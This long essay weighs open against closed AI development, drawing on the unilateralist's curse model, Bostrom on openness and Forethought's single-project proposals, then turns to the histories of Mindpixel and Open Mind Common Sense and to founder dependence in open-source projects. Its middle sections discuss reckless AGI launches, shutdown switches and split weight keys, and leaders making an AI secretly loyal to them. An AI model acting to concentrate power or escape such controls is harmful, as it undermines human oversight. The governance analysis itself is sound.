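The safety argument for closed development is that openness helps careless developers catch up with careful ones, however well volunteers write code. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) presents it through two imaginary developers. Dr. Good wants to spend years testing an AI before switching it on. Dr. Amoral isn't malicious, but he doesn't care what his AI will do, so he can skip the testing and would win a fair race. The hope is that the best researchers will see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him a large enough lead to finish testing. If he publishes the basic principles before then, Dr. Amoral can download them and erase that lead.

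The same thing can happen even if nobody is as careless as Dr. Amoral. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and who can each take some action alone. If the action is in fact harmful, one of them may still overestimate its value and go ahead, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows. This is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

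The mathematics is short. Suppose an AGI is not safe to launch, n people or groups hold a working copy, and each has a probability p of launching it anyway. Each one refrains with probability 1 − p. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one launches is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With one holder, the risk is 5 per cent. With ten holders and the same 5 per cent chance for each, it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. It is about 64 per cent with 20 holders and over 99 per cent with 100.

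Bostrom and colleagues derive p from errors of judgement. In their model, each holder estimates how much good the launch would do, with some random error, and launches if the estimate is above zero. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so no holder is biased towards launching. If the launch's true value is one standard deviation below zero, each holder has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to launch. With four holders, the chance that at least one launches is about 50 per cent.

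The same reasoning applies to a group in which anyone can block a decision. If ten members of a project each hold a veto and each has a 5 per cent chance of using it wrongly, the group has about a 40 per cent chance of blocking a beneficial release. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution. A communal project can't solve the problem of reckless decisions by requiring everyone's consent, because it would then block too many good ones.

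### When holders share information or check one another

The 40 per cent figure assumes that the ten holders make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on one faulty safety test and always made the same decision, the risk would be 5 per cent, the same as for one holder. If no two of them ever made a mistake at the same time, it would be 50 per cent. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that a shared test wrongly clears the system and everybody launches, and that otherwise each holder has about a 1 per cent chance of making its own mistake. Each holder still has a 5 per cent chance of launching by mistake, but the chance that at least one does is about 14 per cent.

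Open development tends to make different laboratories' mistakes less independent. Bostrom points out that laboratories that can all use the same code may build AIs with the same flaw. This lowers the chance that somebody launches a bad system, but also means that many people may launch one at once.

In the formula, p is also fixed and each holder can act without consulting anybody. The holders could instead share what they know, vote or let one person decide. The chances below follow from Bostrom and colleagues' model, assuming five holders with independent errors and a true value of launching one standard deviation below zero.

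| How the five holders decide | Chance of a harmful launch |
|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58 per cent |
| One of them decides for all five | 16 per cent |
| They take a majority vote | 3 per cent |
| They pool their evidence and act on the average estimate | 1 per cent |

Putting one person in charge is much better than letting everyone act alone. A vote is better still, because three of the five would have to make the same mistake, and pooling the evidence is best, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the single decider with a rule that the tallest person able to act makes the decision, and point out that this gives no protection if that person is biased.

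Holders who cannot communicate can still protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence before launching. In the same model, if launching is equally likely beforehand to be good or bad, four holders do best when each launches only if their estimate of its value is more than one standard deviation above zero. This cuts the chance of a harmful launch in the earlier example from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

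*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains why a careful person would raise the bar in this way. In its example, each scientist in a group must decide whether to write a paper that may be dangerous. A scientist's decision matters only if nobody else writes the paper, and in that case the others probably thought it was a bad idea, which is a reason to distrust one's own favourable impression. But if everybody reasoned like this and kept silent, their silence would carry no information, so the best strategy is to write the paper only some of the time. With 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, each one with a favourable impression should write it about 15 per cent of the time. If the paper is harmful, this lowers the chance that somebody writes it from about 99 per cent to about 43 per cent. A majority vote would lower it to about 2 per cent.

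The argument for restricting copies depends on whether the people who hold them would follow shared safety rules. If the ten holders in the first example allowed a launch only when two of them had independently judged it safe, the risk would fall from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent. But anyone who has downloaded the whole system can launch it without asking for a second opinion. Agreements do sometimes hold without a single owner. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because of safety concerns. They kept to the pause until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Those microbiologists belonged to one profession and could be found and persuaded, but a developer who posts a file on the internet will never know who has it.

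*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has done more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. People already have plenty of reasons to conform, such as loyalty, fear of punishment and hope of promotion, and the essay warns that a general rule against acting alone would add another. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have supported Ellsberg.

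But whistleblowing and launching an AGI carry different risks. A commenter on the essay proposed that people think unilaterally and act multilaterally. In an AI project, this would mean protecting anyone who publishes criticism and requiring several people to approve a launch. A sole owner who keeps everything secret can prevent both reckless launches and leaks.

### Openness and the race to finish

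Bostrom's paper on openness covers the whole period before a launch, when developers compete to be first. He considers both the control problem, which is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people or institutions an AI empowers use it for the common good.

He thought openness about code and research would make the race closer, because developers with the same methods would differ mainly in their computing power and data. A developer with a long lead can stop without being overtaken. Suppose the AI works but its controls need six more months of work. If a dozen rivals are a few weeks behind, whoever stops for six months will lose, and at least one of the dozen will probably go ahead without the controls. The same applies if safety slows the system down. A developer far in front could use a safe AI that ran at a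 hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one, at least while it negotiated with everybody else, but a developer in a close race could not.

Bostrom agreed with supporters of openness that it would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. But he was less sure who would gain, because if everyone had the same methods, whoever owned the most computers would have the most capable AI. That would favour governments and people who are already rich. He also doubted that many separately controlled AIs would keep each other in check, since they might share the same flaw or all stop serving human interests.

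Outsiders could still help, particularly with safety. Developers who overestimate an AI's abilities soon learn of the mistake when it fails at a task, but those who overestimate its safety may not learn of it until it is too late. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism. They may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everybody, than on making somebody else's product more powerful.

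Bostrom therefore judged openness separately for each kind of information a project might publish. He thought openness about safety methods was clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's values, goals and governance. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare, but it could also make rivals race harder. He thought openness about code and scientific results was good in the short term but probably harmful in the last stages before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

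A project could in theory publish its early work and stop publishing later. Information released many years before anyone builds an advanced AI would spread anyway and wouldn't affect the final race. But a developer who can stop sharing at any time has made no reliable promise to share the benefits. Bostrom noted that OpenAI had made openness part of its identity, but the company later became less open.

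His argument about pausing depends on one developer having a long lead, and secrecy alone doesn't create that lead. The companies that keep their most advanced models closed are still racing each other. A developer would be free of the pressure to race only if it had no close rivals, which is why some people who worry about the race propose a single project.

### One project for the West

A single controller can make mistakes too. A company that launches ten systems in turn, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of disaster, runs the same total risk as ten holders, about 40 per cent. The risk of each launch may exceed 5 per cent if nobody outside the company can examine its work. The controller may also want the power for itself, as Bill Hibbard feared. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that the fear of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values was justified, and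 that AI safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought asked whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects into one. It found the answer very unclear, but its best guess was no, because merging would put too much power in one place.

The strongest reason to merge is that companies in one project would no longer race each other. Forethought suggested the gain might be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete, and governments could instead regulate several companies so that none gained by neglecting safety. Companies also have some reasons to compete on safety. They inspect each other's systems, publish research to look responsible and sell to customers who may prefer a safer product.

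The effect on the race with China was harder to judge. A project with all the West's AI computing power might build a lead that let it slow down when the danger was greatest. But China might merge its own projects in response, a merged project could be bureaucratic, and politicians who had created it to beat China might refuse to let it pause. The effect on security was also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on defending them, but it would be a more valuable target.

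Forethought was more confident that a single project would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose the project's misconduct. The project would not need to sell its best systems to keep its customers, so everybody else would have less capable AI. It would work closely with the US government, which would remove another independent source of power. Its leaders could more easily make an AI secretly loyal to them, because fewer outside experts could detect the loyalty. The project could have written limits on its authority, but Forethought had seen no plan that would clearly stop it from ignoring them once it was powerful enough. The government could require a monopoly to keep offering its services but later change that policy, whereas competing companies have to keep offering theirs to survive.

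Forethought said it might be wrong if only a single project could protect its models from theft, or if regulation of several companies would fail. Its view also depended partly on its estimate that the chance of disaster from AI that doesn't do what people intend is under 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a better chance of slowing AI development.

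Forethought was comparing one closed project with several, so this was not an argument for open source. But it suggested a limited kind of sharing to stop one company from getting too far ahead. The leading company could be required to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rival projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours one project after all, provided several countries control it. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs elsewhere so that the project could slow down without losing its lead. The US would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide ordinary questions alone. Major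 decisions, such as what goals to give an AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the US could block them but would need other founders' support to pass them.

The proposal backs up votes with physical and technical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down all of them. If engineers could make such a system work, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The note acknowledges that the list of founders would be unjust to most of the world's population, and that abuse of concentrated power remains one of the main concerns. Still, the design combines secrecy with shared control. No single country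 could take over the project merely by ignoring the others' votes, because it would not have the complete weights.

### Secrecy, small teams and sole ownership

Yudkowsky's objections and Wilson's experience support a small team, but mainly for the early design of a system that nobody yet knows how to build. Such a team can still publish everything it writes. Corwin and Reed gave good reasons to expect the team to grow after the early design, and the leading companies have since grown far larger than Wilson imagined.

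The safety argument supports secrecy only for code, weights and detailed methods that would let a careless holder launch something dangerous, and it becomes stronger as a project gets closer to producing them. It does not apply to safety research or to how a project makes decisions, both of which Bostrom wanted developers to share. It also does not apply to a database of everyday facts or a program that nobody could use to do serious harm. The founder of a volunteer project may have other reasons for keeping such work closed, but would need a separate argument that releasing it was dangerous.

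None of these arguments shows that the controller should be one person or one company. Preventing a reckless launch requires one binding decision, which a council can make as well as an owner can. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a council of independent judges is considerably safer. A sole owner can decide faster, without having to persuade anyone, which could matter in an emergency. But speed is useful only if the owner's judgement is good, and contributors who have handed over both the work and the decision have little protection if it isn't.

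## Two volunteer AI projects that lost their leaders in 2006

Mindpixel and Open Mind Common Sense were websites where volunteers typed in facts too obvious for most people to write down, such as that rain is wet. Chris McKinstry, a Canadian who operated telescopes for an observatory in Chile, started Mindpixel in July 2000. Open Mind opened to the public the same year, led by Push Singh at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab. Both men died by suicide in 2006, McKinstry on 23 January and Singh on 28 February.

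People still use Open Mind's data, but Mindpixel's website is gone and much of its database may be too. Singh's team let anyone download its data, while McKinstry doesn't seem to have offered the public a complete copy of his. The two projects are weaker evidence than they seem that open work outlives its founder, because Open Mind also had MIT behind it and Mindpixel went offline four months before McKinstry died.

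### How Mindpixel checked its statements

*Chris McKinstry Replies* contains McKinstry's answers to questions from readers of the technology site Slashdot. He explained that while preparing a conversation program for a 1995 contest, he decided that yes-or-no answers were enough to tell a person from a machine. If so, a neural network trained on a large collection of statements that people had marked true or false might answer as a person would. He emailed Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who replied that this was possible but the collection would have to be enormous. McKinstry gathered about 450,000 items through a web form in 1995. Mindpixel was a bigger attempt, with a system for checking submissions.

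A volunteer wrote a one-line statement that should be clearly true or false to anyone, such as "Pizza is food". Before submitting it, the volunteer had to judge 20 of other people's statements. The site then showed the new statement to 20 anonymous participants and kept it only if their answers were consistent. People who often disagreed with the majority or whose statements divided opinion lost standing, and the site eventually excluded them.

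The number of checkers may have changed, or McKinstry may have described it differently at different times. A comment on Slashdot's *(Artificial) Mind Meld* (2000), apparently by McKinstry, gives the number as 30. The commenter adds that he didn't allow "unknown" as an answer, because people often agree about statements they believe have no definite answer.

Each volunteer makes 20 judgements for every statement they submit, which is just enough if each statement needs 20 checkers. If each needed 30, the site would be ten judgements short per statement unless some people did extra checking. Mindpixel had about 1.4 million statements in January 2004. If all of them had passed the test with 20 checkers, volunteers had made at least 28 million judgements.

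Slashdot readers were unimpressed by some of the unchecked entries, such as "What is the sky?" and "Does kissing give you cooties?" A commenter, apparently McKinstry, replied that the filter would remove anything without a stable answer. Another reader objected that no list could be long enough, since "1 is less than 2" and "2 is less than 3" begin an infinite series. The reply was that a program could work out the rule from enough examples, much as a scanner reconstructs a brain image from a limited number of X-rays.

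McKinstry treated that theory as separate from the project, which was meant to collect the data and help other people use it. In *Artificial Reality*, McKinstry (2001) described the database as a training set and a "playroom" for AIs that researchers had yet to create. He said that the database itself was not intelligent, but that a program that could handle every statement in it would be ready to deal with people.

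### How Open Mind's sentences became ConceptNet

MIT Media Lab's *Open Mind Common Sense* had the similar aim of giving computers the millions of small pieces of knowledge that make up common sense, but Singh wanted people to write freely. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) describes about 25 activities for visitors to the site. One showed a two-sentence story in which Bob has a cold and goes to the doctor. Visitors supplied what a reader would need to know to understand it, such as that people with colds sneeze. Others gave visitors a sentence to complete, such as "A hammer is for ...".

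Singh chose plain English because he couldn't expect casual visitors to learn the formal logic that Cycorp's staff used for Cyc. The disadvantage was that a program could do little with the raw sentences. ConceptNet, which Singh developed with Hugo Liu, turned them into a network of ideas connected by labelled links. Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, set out the process:

1. A volunteer fills in the blanks to make the sentence "The effect of falling off a bike is you get hurt". One of about 50 rules recognises this pattern and creates a link, labelled EffectOf, between the two phrases.
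2. The program corrects the spelling, removes words such as "the" and reduces the rest to a basic form, so that "apples" becomes "apple".
3. If several people have entered the same fact, the program merges their entries into one link and records how many there were.
4. The program fills some gaps by inference. If apples, bananas and peaches are all fruit and all sweet, it adds a link saying that fruit is sweet. It marks such links as inferred and gives them less weight.

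In 2004 this process turned about 700,000 sentences into 1.6 million links between 300,000 ideas. Roughly 1.25 million of the links recorded only a general association, such as the one between "wedding dress" and "veil". The other 400,000 or so recorded more specific relationships, such as the fact that people use a fireplace to burn wood.

Open Mind had no equivalent of Mindpixel's 20 checkers, so more nonsense got in. Havasi, Speer and Alonso's *ConceptNet 3* cites a 2002 study in which human judges rated about three quarters of a random sample of statements as largely true. It also lists failures such as "A garage is for asdfghjkl". Independent repetition of a statement was a partial check on its accuracy. By 2007, for example, 101 people had told the site that dogs are a kind of animal.

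ConceptNet was easy to use, though. Liu and Singh reported that MIT students had built working programs with it within a semester, including a phrasebook that suggested useful foreign phrases for a place such as a restaurant. Mindpixel's statements were better suited to testing an AI that nobody had yet built. People therefore had more reason to maintain ConceptNet, whoever owned it, which complicates any comparison of how long the two projects lasted.

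### Votes, shares and copies

McKinstry promised that Mindpixel would be the more communal project. He told Slashdot's readers that contributors would vote on everything from data collection to the distribution of research funds, and that he would allocate votes according to how much data each person had contributed. Somebody with 1,000 accepted statements would presumably have had 100 times as many votes as somebody with ten, which is closer to how shareholders vote than to a cooperative's rule of one vote per member. He also promised contributors shares in any future value of the database, in proportion to the number of validated statements they had created.

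There seems to be no record that McKinstry ever held a vote or issued a share. The interview that timothy posted describes the votes in the future tense, because the site had not yet opened when McKinstry wrote his answers. The shares also depended on the database earning money, and there is no sign that it did. Even a contributor with a vote and shares would not necessarily have had a copy of the data or the right to publish one.

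McKinstry did plan to release the data to researchers in the project's second phase and give them some of the site's advertising money. He later worked with the cognitive scientists Rick Dale and Michael Spivey on an experiment that used some of the statements. But he held the database himself, and the site ran on a server that he used for free and could lose at any time. When a student asked what support staff a new research leader should expect, McKinstry told the student to expect to be "writing all your own code for a very long time". A project run this way has nobody else ready to make repairs when its leader can't make them.

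Singh mentions neither votes nor shares in the 2002 paper, but says the team had already put the data on its website for anyone to download in several formats. By 2004, the ConceptNet network and the software for using it were available in the same way. MIT had the servers and Singh's group made the decisions, so Open Mind's volunteers had no more control than Mindpixel's, but they could keep a copy of the data.

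Outsiders could certainly download Open Mind's data in 2006, but it is less clear whether they had an explicit right to publish a changed version. Singh called the data a free resource without naming a licence. ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, as it stood in December 2025, offers the network under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they credit the source and release adaptations on the same terms. The page also displays a sample fact from Open Mind under the looser Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which requires only credit. Neither licence can have applied when Singh died, because Creative Commons didn't publish version 4.0 until 2013.

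### The plan to link the databases

In September 2000, when both projects were new, Slashdot quoted a news report that they would link their databases "at the back end". The websites would stay separate, but each project could use whatever volunteers entered into the other. The comment apparently by McKinstry was friendly and said that Mindpixel would fund all promising ways of using its data, including MIT's Open Mind projects. Open Mind had more money, though, so it was more likely to help Mindpixel than the reverse.

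The plan seems to have come to nothing. In the 2002 paper, Singh thanked another researcher, Erik Mueller, for the contents of a database called ThoughtTreasure, but didn't mention Mindpixel. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) lists ConceptNet's sources in detail and doesn't include Mindpixel. Both papers could have omitted a small exchange of data, but they would probably have mentioned a working link between the databases.

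If the link had regularly copied each project's data to the other, MIT would have had Mindpixel's statements when McKinstry lost the server. A link that only let each website look things up on the other's machine would have stopped working when Mindpixel did. Also in 2000, Johan Pouwelse had proposed public databases with complete copies at several sites.

### What happened in 2005 and 2006

Mindpixel lost its free server on 20 September 2005 and stopped working. McKinstry was rewriting the software as Mindpixel 2 and planned to put it on a new server in France. By one account he closed the project in December. He died on 23 January 2006, and Mindpixel 2 seems never to have opened.

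The site was already offline that autumn, so his death did not take it down, but it did end the only known effort to bring it back. If the site had been running in January 2006, somebody else would have needed the passwords, the money and the inclination to keep it going. Because it was offline, a successor would also have had to find a server and finish the new software.

Open Mind was in a much better position when Singh died on 28 February, five weeks after McKinstry. Ethan Zuckerman, who heard Singh speak in June 2005, had written that the project held more than 750,000 items and that its team was building several tools from them. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies* (2008), MIT was about to make Singh a professor so that he could continue the work.

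The handover had some problems. After Singh's death, a reader who signed as vijay commented under Zuckerman's post that most of Open Mind no longer worked and that few people seemed to be pursuing it. That may have been true of the original website, but several of Singh's colleagues were building a replacement.

### Who carried Open Mind on

Catherine Havasi had been one of the undergraduates who built the first Open Mind site. In 2007, when she was at Brandeis University, she published ConceptNet 3 with Robyn Speer and Jason Alonso, both at the Media Lab.

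Their new version came with a new website, Open Mind Commons, where visitors could rate existing statements. The site also looked for gaps in its data. If two things had many facts in common, it would take a fact about one and prompt a visitor to say whether it was true of the other. Havasi and colleagues wanted this to improve the data and show volunteers that their entries had some effect. Zuckerman had noticed that people using the first site found it hard to see where their contributions went or what the system did with them.

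Other staff had stayed as well. Henry Lieberman supervised *Learning Common Sense Knowledge from User Interaction and Principal Component Analysis* (Speer, 2007), an MIT master's thesis that was part of the Open Mind project. Lieberman, a research scientist, had taught a Media Lab course on common-sense reasoning in 2002 and 2003, when his students were among the early users of ConceptNet's predecessor. The project therefore still had a supervisor who knew the work, a member of the original team and new graduate students who could earn degrees by improving it.

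It also had branches elsewhere. A group at the Federal University of São Carlos in Brazil started a Portuguese version in 2005, which had collected more than 160,000 statements by 2007. GlobalMind, which began in 2006, collected statements in Korean, Japanese and Chinese.

In 2010 Havasi, Speer, Alonso and Dennis Clark founded Luminoso, a company that uses ConceptNet to analyse text such as customer reviews. Luminoso then took over much of the work on ConceptNet. Two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper on ConceptNet 5.5 worked at the company, and the third was at Union College in New York State. According to the project's own description as of December 2025, ConceptNet was an open-source project of Luminoso, and Speer led its development.

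### Where the data went

By 2016 ConceptNet had more than 21 million links between over 8 million words and phrases, but most of this growth did not come from Open Mind's volunteers. Speer and colleagues took 18.1 million of the links, about 86 per cent, from Wiktionary, a free dictionary written by its own volunteers. They said much of the network's character still came from Open Mind and from word games designed to collect common knowledge. A dictionary can supply synonyms and translations but is less likely to include everyday facts, such as that people use cars for driving.

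Havasi writes in *Open Mind Common Sense* that the team worked with Nihon Unisys to collect facts from the public in Japanese until 2016, and that it no longer actively collects them. People who want ConceptNet to understand a new term can add it to Wiktionary, and a future version may include it. According to ConceptNet's blog post about version 5.8, the maintainers had already filtered out the work of a few particularly unhelpful Open Mind contributors and were now filtering more of the data from the public.

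Researchers outside the project have continued to use its data. *TransOMCS* (2020) took about 207,000 English facts from ConceptNet, nearly all of the kinds that Open Mind had originally collected. A program compared these facts with 37.9 million diagrams of how words relate in sentences to identify which grammatical patterns tend to express common sense. It could then look for new facts of the same kinds without volunteers.

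Open Mind's product has thus lasted, but volunteers no longer have a site to type into, and the people who maintain the network work mostly for a company. This would probably satisfy volunteers who cared about the data, though those who enjoyed taking part would have to go elsewhere.

At least some of Mindpixel's data also survived. In January 2008 the journal *Psychological Science* published the experiment by McKinstry, Dale and Spivey, which used a small set of Mindpixel statements to show that people's movements reveal something of how they reach a decision. In early 2011, Mindpixel's old web address led to an "IQ test" made from validated statements. The programmer Bob Mottram also published a common-sense program that uses the Mindpixel collection, in a version dated March 2015. It is uncertain whether anyone still has all 1.4 million statements.

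### How many people contributed

Published counts of Open Mind's contributors range from about 8,000 to more than 35,000. Much of the difference is due to growth between the dates of the counts. Each average in the last column is the count of items divided by the matching count of contributors.

| Source | Date | Items in English | Contributors | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 2002 | about 400,000 | about 8,000 | 50 |
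| Liu and Singh | 2004 | over 700,000 | over 14,000 | 50 |
| Zuckerman | June 2005 | over 750,000 | roughly 16,000 | 47 |
| Havasi and colleagues | 2007 | over 700,000 | 14,000 registered | 50 |
| Havasi | undated, after 2016 | over 1 million | over 35,000 | 29 |

The apparent fall between 2005 and 2007 is probably not real. Both figures in the 2007 paper match those from 2004, so they may be the 2004 figures reused. Zuckerman's figure could also include people who registered but never wrote anything, or who wrote in another language.

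The final total is harder to explain because the number of contributors rose from 14,000 to 35,000 while the number of sentences grew by only about 300,000, or roughly 14 per new contributor. Later volunteers may have been less committed, or Havasi may have counted people whom earlier reports left out. Some accounts give just over 15,000 contributors for the same million sentences, perhaps because they combine a recent count of sentences with an old count of people. It seems safe to say that at least 14,000 people contributed in English by 2004 and that the total later rose, possibly to more than 35,000.

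ConceptNet's size is a poor measure of how much volunteers contributed. The 700,000 sentences produced 300,000 ideas in 2004 but only a little over 150,000 in ConceptNet 3, which grouped more phrases together.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count for Mindpixel. McKinstry hoped for millions of users. James Rogers, a critic who had exchanged emails with him, guessed in September 2000 that tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands had taken part, but later descriptions mention only thousands. Prospect reports 1.5 million submissions, compared with the 1.4 million statements reported for January 2004. The higher figure could be more recent or include statements that had not passed the checks.

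### Openness or MIT?

The people who continued Open Mind in 2006 and 2007 were mostly insiders. Havasi had helped build the original site, Speer was working on the project at the Media Lab, and Lieberman was on the lab's staff. They could probably have obtained the files even if Singh had never let the public download them. Openness therefore seems to have added little to what MIT already provided in the first few years after Singh's death.

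MIT had given Open Mind a lot of support. Singh thanked nine undergraduates for building the site and the Media Lab's sponsors for supporting the project. A Slashdot reader who disapproved of the lab's corporate funding put its 1995 budget at $25 million, mostly from 95 companies. Only a small part of that can have gone to Open Mind, but McKinstry was depending on a free server. MIT also had a steady supply of students who needed projects, so a successor could work on Open Mind as part of a degree, while anyone who took over Mindpixel would have had to do it as a hobby.

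Cyc is a useful third case because it had an institution behind it but was mostly closed. It began in 1984, and twenty years later Liu and Singh noted that the public still could not get its full contents. Cycorp's employees kept adding to it throughout. Cyc did not lose its leader during that time, so it doesn't show whether a project can survive such a loss, but it does show that paid staff can sustain a mostly closed collection of common-sense facts for decades.

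The case for openness is stronger after the work left MIT. Havasi and Speer needed to use the data at their new company. An open licence would have allowed this without anyone's permission, although MIT might well have given permission to the people who had done the work. Openness probably helped outside work such as *TransOMCS* more, because researchers with no connection to the project could use the data without asking anybody. Each such user also leaves another copy of the data.

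ConceptNet's list of sources also includes OpenCyc, a freely available part of Cyc that Cycorp "formerly hosted", and facts from Verbosity, a word game whose organisers no longer run it. ConceptNet has kept the facts from both, which is better evidence for the value of copies than Singh's case because different people now maintain the data. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the game's organisers could have handed over their data by private agreement.

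Nobody can tell from these projects how much openness contributed to Open Mind's survival. MIT's staff and servers best explain why Open Mind could keep collecting facts after Singh died, but free copies probably did more to help outsiders use the data later.

A university server might have kept Mindpixel's site running in September 2005, and paid colleagues could have finished the new software. A public copy of the database would have done neither, but it would have been much easier to arrange. If each statement was about 50 characters long, all 1.4 million would have taken up about 70 megabytes, a tenth of an ordinary CD. Any volunteer could have kept a full copy if McKinstry had put the database online for download before the server went down.

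## What a sparkplug leader does, and how far projects depend on one

When Chris McKinstry died, nobody was ready to finish Mindpixel's new software. Many open-source projects depend just as heavily on one person. Researchers have measured how common this is and followed thousands of projects to see what happened after that person left.

### Five jobs, often for one person

The Rensselaerville Institute, which supports volunteer projects in American communities, calls the residents who get them going "Sparkplugs". In a volunteer software project, a sparkplug leader usually has five jobs:

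- write the first code that runs;
- divide the rest of the work into pieces that other people can do;
- answer newcomers and look at what they send in;
- settle disputes;
- find money for things volunteers can't supply, such as servers.

An email from April 2001 shows why the first two matter. In *full-time open-source AI volunteer*, Gonzalez (2001) offered to work on "Coding a Transhuman AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan for building an AI. Gonzalez, a web developer, had lost his job a month earlier and had plenty of time. But the project had not yet chosen a programming language, so he proposed to start by reading the plan and some textbooks. A leader with a working prototype could have given him a bug to fix right away.

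A project's owner may have no interest in doing these jobs. GitHub, which runs the largest website for sharing code, released an Android app called PocketHub and later stopped maintaining it. One GitHub employee was the main author of 78 per cent of the app's source files. When Avelino, Passos and colleagues examined the project for *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), it was almost inactive, with three people working on it in their spare time.

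Unlike a manager, who can tell employees what to do, a sparkplug has to give volunteers a reason to do it. The sparkplug is also not always the most prolific programmer. Avelino and colleagues heard of founders who wrote most of the early code, then became leaders or mentors and programmed much less. *Invisible Labor* (2025), a study of why long-term contributors leave open-source projects, cites research in which communication and team-building skills were strong predictors of leadership.

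One person often has all five jobs because most projects begin with one person. According to *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025), the top 1,000 projects on GitHub have 80 contributors on average, but most projects on sites like GitHub never move beyond a single leader. A group can share the jobs instead. In *A single leader isn't the only way* (2025), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, kleptog argued that projects need "leadership" more than a leader, and that a council is harder to set up but more stable.

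### How one person can start or end a project

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled situations in which each person's choice depends on how many others have made the same one. A person's threshold is the number of others who must make that choice before that person will.

Suppose 100 people might contribute to an AI project, and each will join once a certain number of others have. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts work alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. Without the person at 0, nobody joins, although the other 99 are as willing as before. An outsider comparing the two groups would see a busy project and an inactive mailing list, and might wrongly conclude that people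 in the busy one cared more.

The project can also collapse after one person leaves. Suppose people leave when they have fewer colleagues than their threshold. With all 100 at work, each has 99 colleagues. If the person with threshold 0 leaves, everybody else has 98, which is too few for the person with threshold 99. When that person leaves, the rest have 97, which is too few for the person with threshold 98, and so on until nobody is left.

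Losing someone else would do less damage. If the person with threshold 50 left, the departures would stop with 50 people still working. The more willing a person is to work with few others, the more damage their departure does.

Working code can make the group much sturdier. Suppose the project now has a useful program, which lowers every threshold by five, to a minimum of 0. The most reluctant person now needs only 94 colleagues to stay. When the founder leaves, the other 99 people still have 98 colleagues each, so nobody follows. The group could lose its five most willing members and keep the other 95. But if it lost the six most willing, the other 94 would have only 93 colleagues each, and everyone would again leave one by one.

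The code would also let the group start again from nothing without its founder, because five of the others would now begin work alone. A founder who produces something useful early therefore makes the project less dependent on them. Producing something useful may take longer in AI than elsewhere, as Yudkowsky warned, and the thresholds would stay high until it happened.

The example is so fragile partly because the thresholds are evenly spaced and people follow them exactly. Volunteers who have learned the code may need fewer colleagues to stay than they needed to join. If everyone needed one fewer, the founder's departure would cause no others. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who belongs to the group. A plausible reason is that somebody who joins on a whim can fill a gap that would otherwise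 have stopped everyone else from joining.

The model may also understate a leader's importance, because it counts every colleague equally. Some volunteers join to work with one particular person, and no number of other colleagues would replace that person.

### Counting the people a project cannot lose

In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the mailing list for the Python programming language to imagine reading that the language's creator, Guido van Rossum, had died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum. Avelino and colleagues tell this story to introduce their 2016 method of estimating the truck factor, a measure of such dependence.

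Their program works in five steps:

1. It lists the project's source files, leaving out documentation and code from other projects.
2. It merges the accounts of anyone who seems to have used several names or email addresses.
3. It finds out who created each file and who changed it.
4. It scores how well each of these developers probably knows the file, and counts those with high scores as its authors.
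5. It removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until less than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

The score in step 4 is the degree of authorship:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

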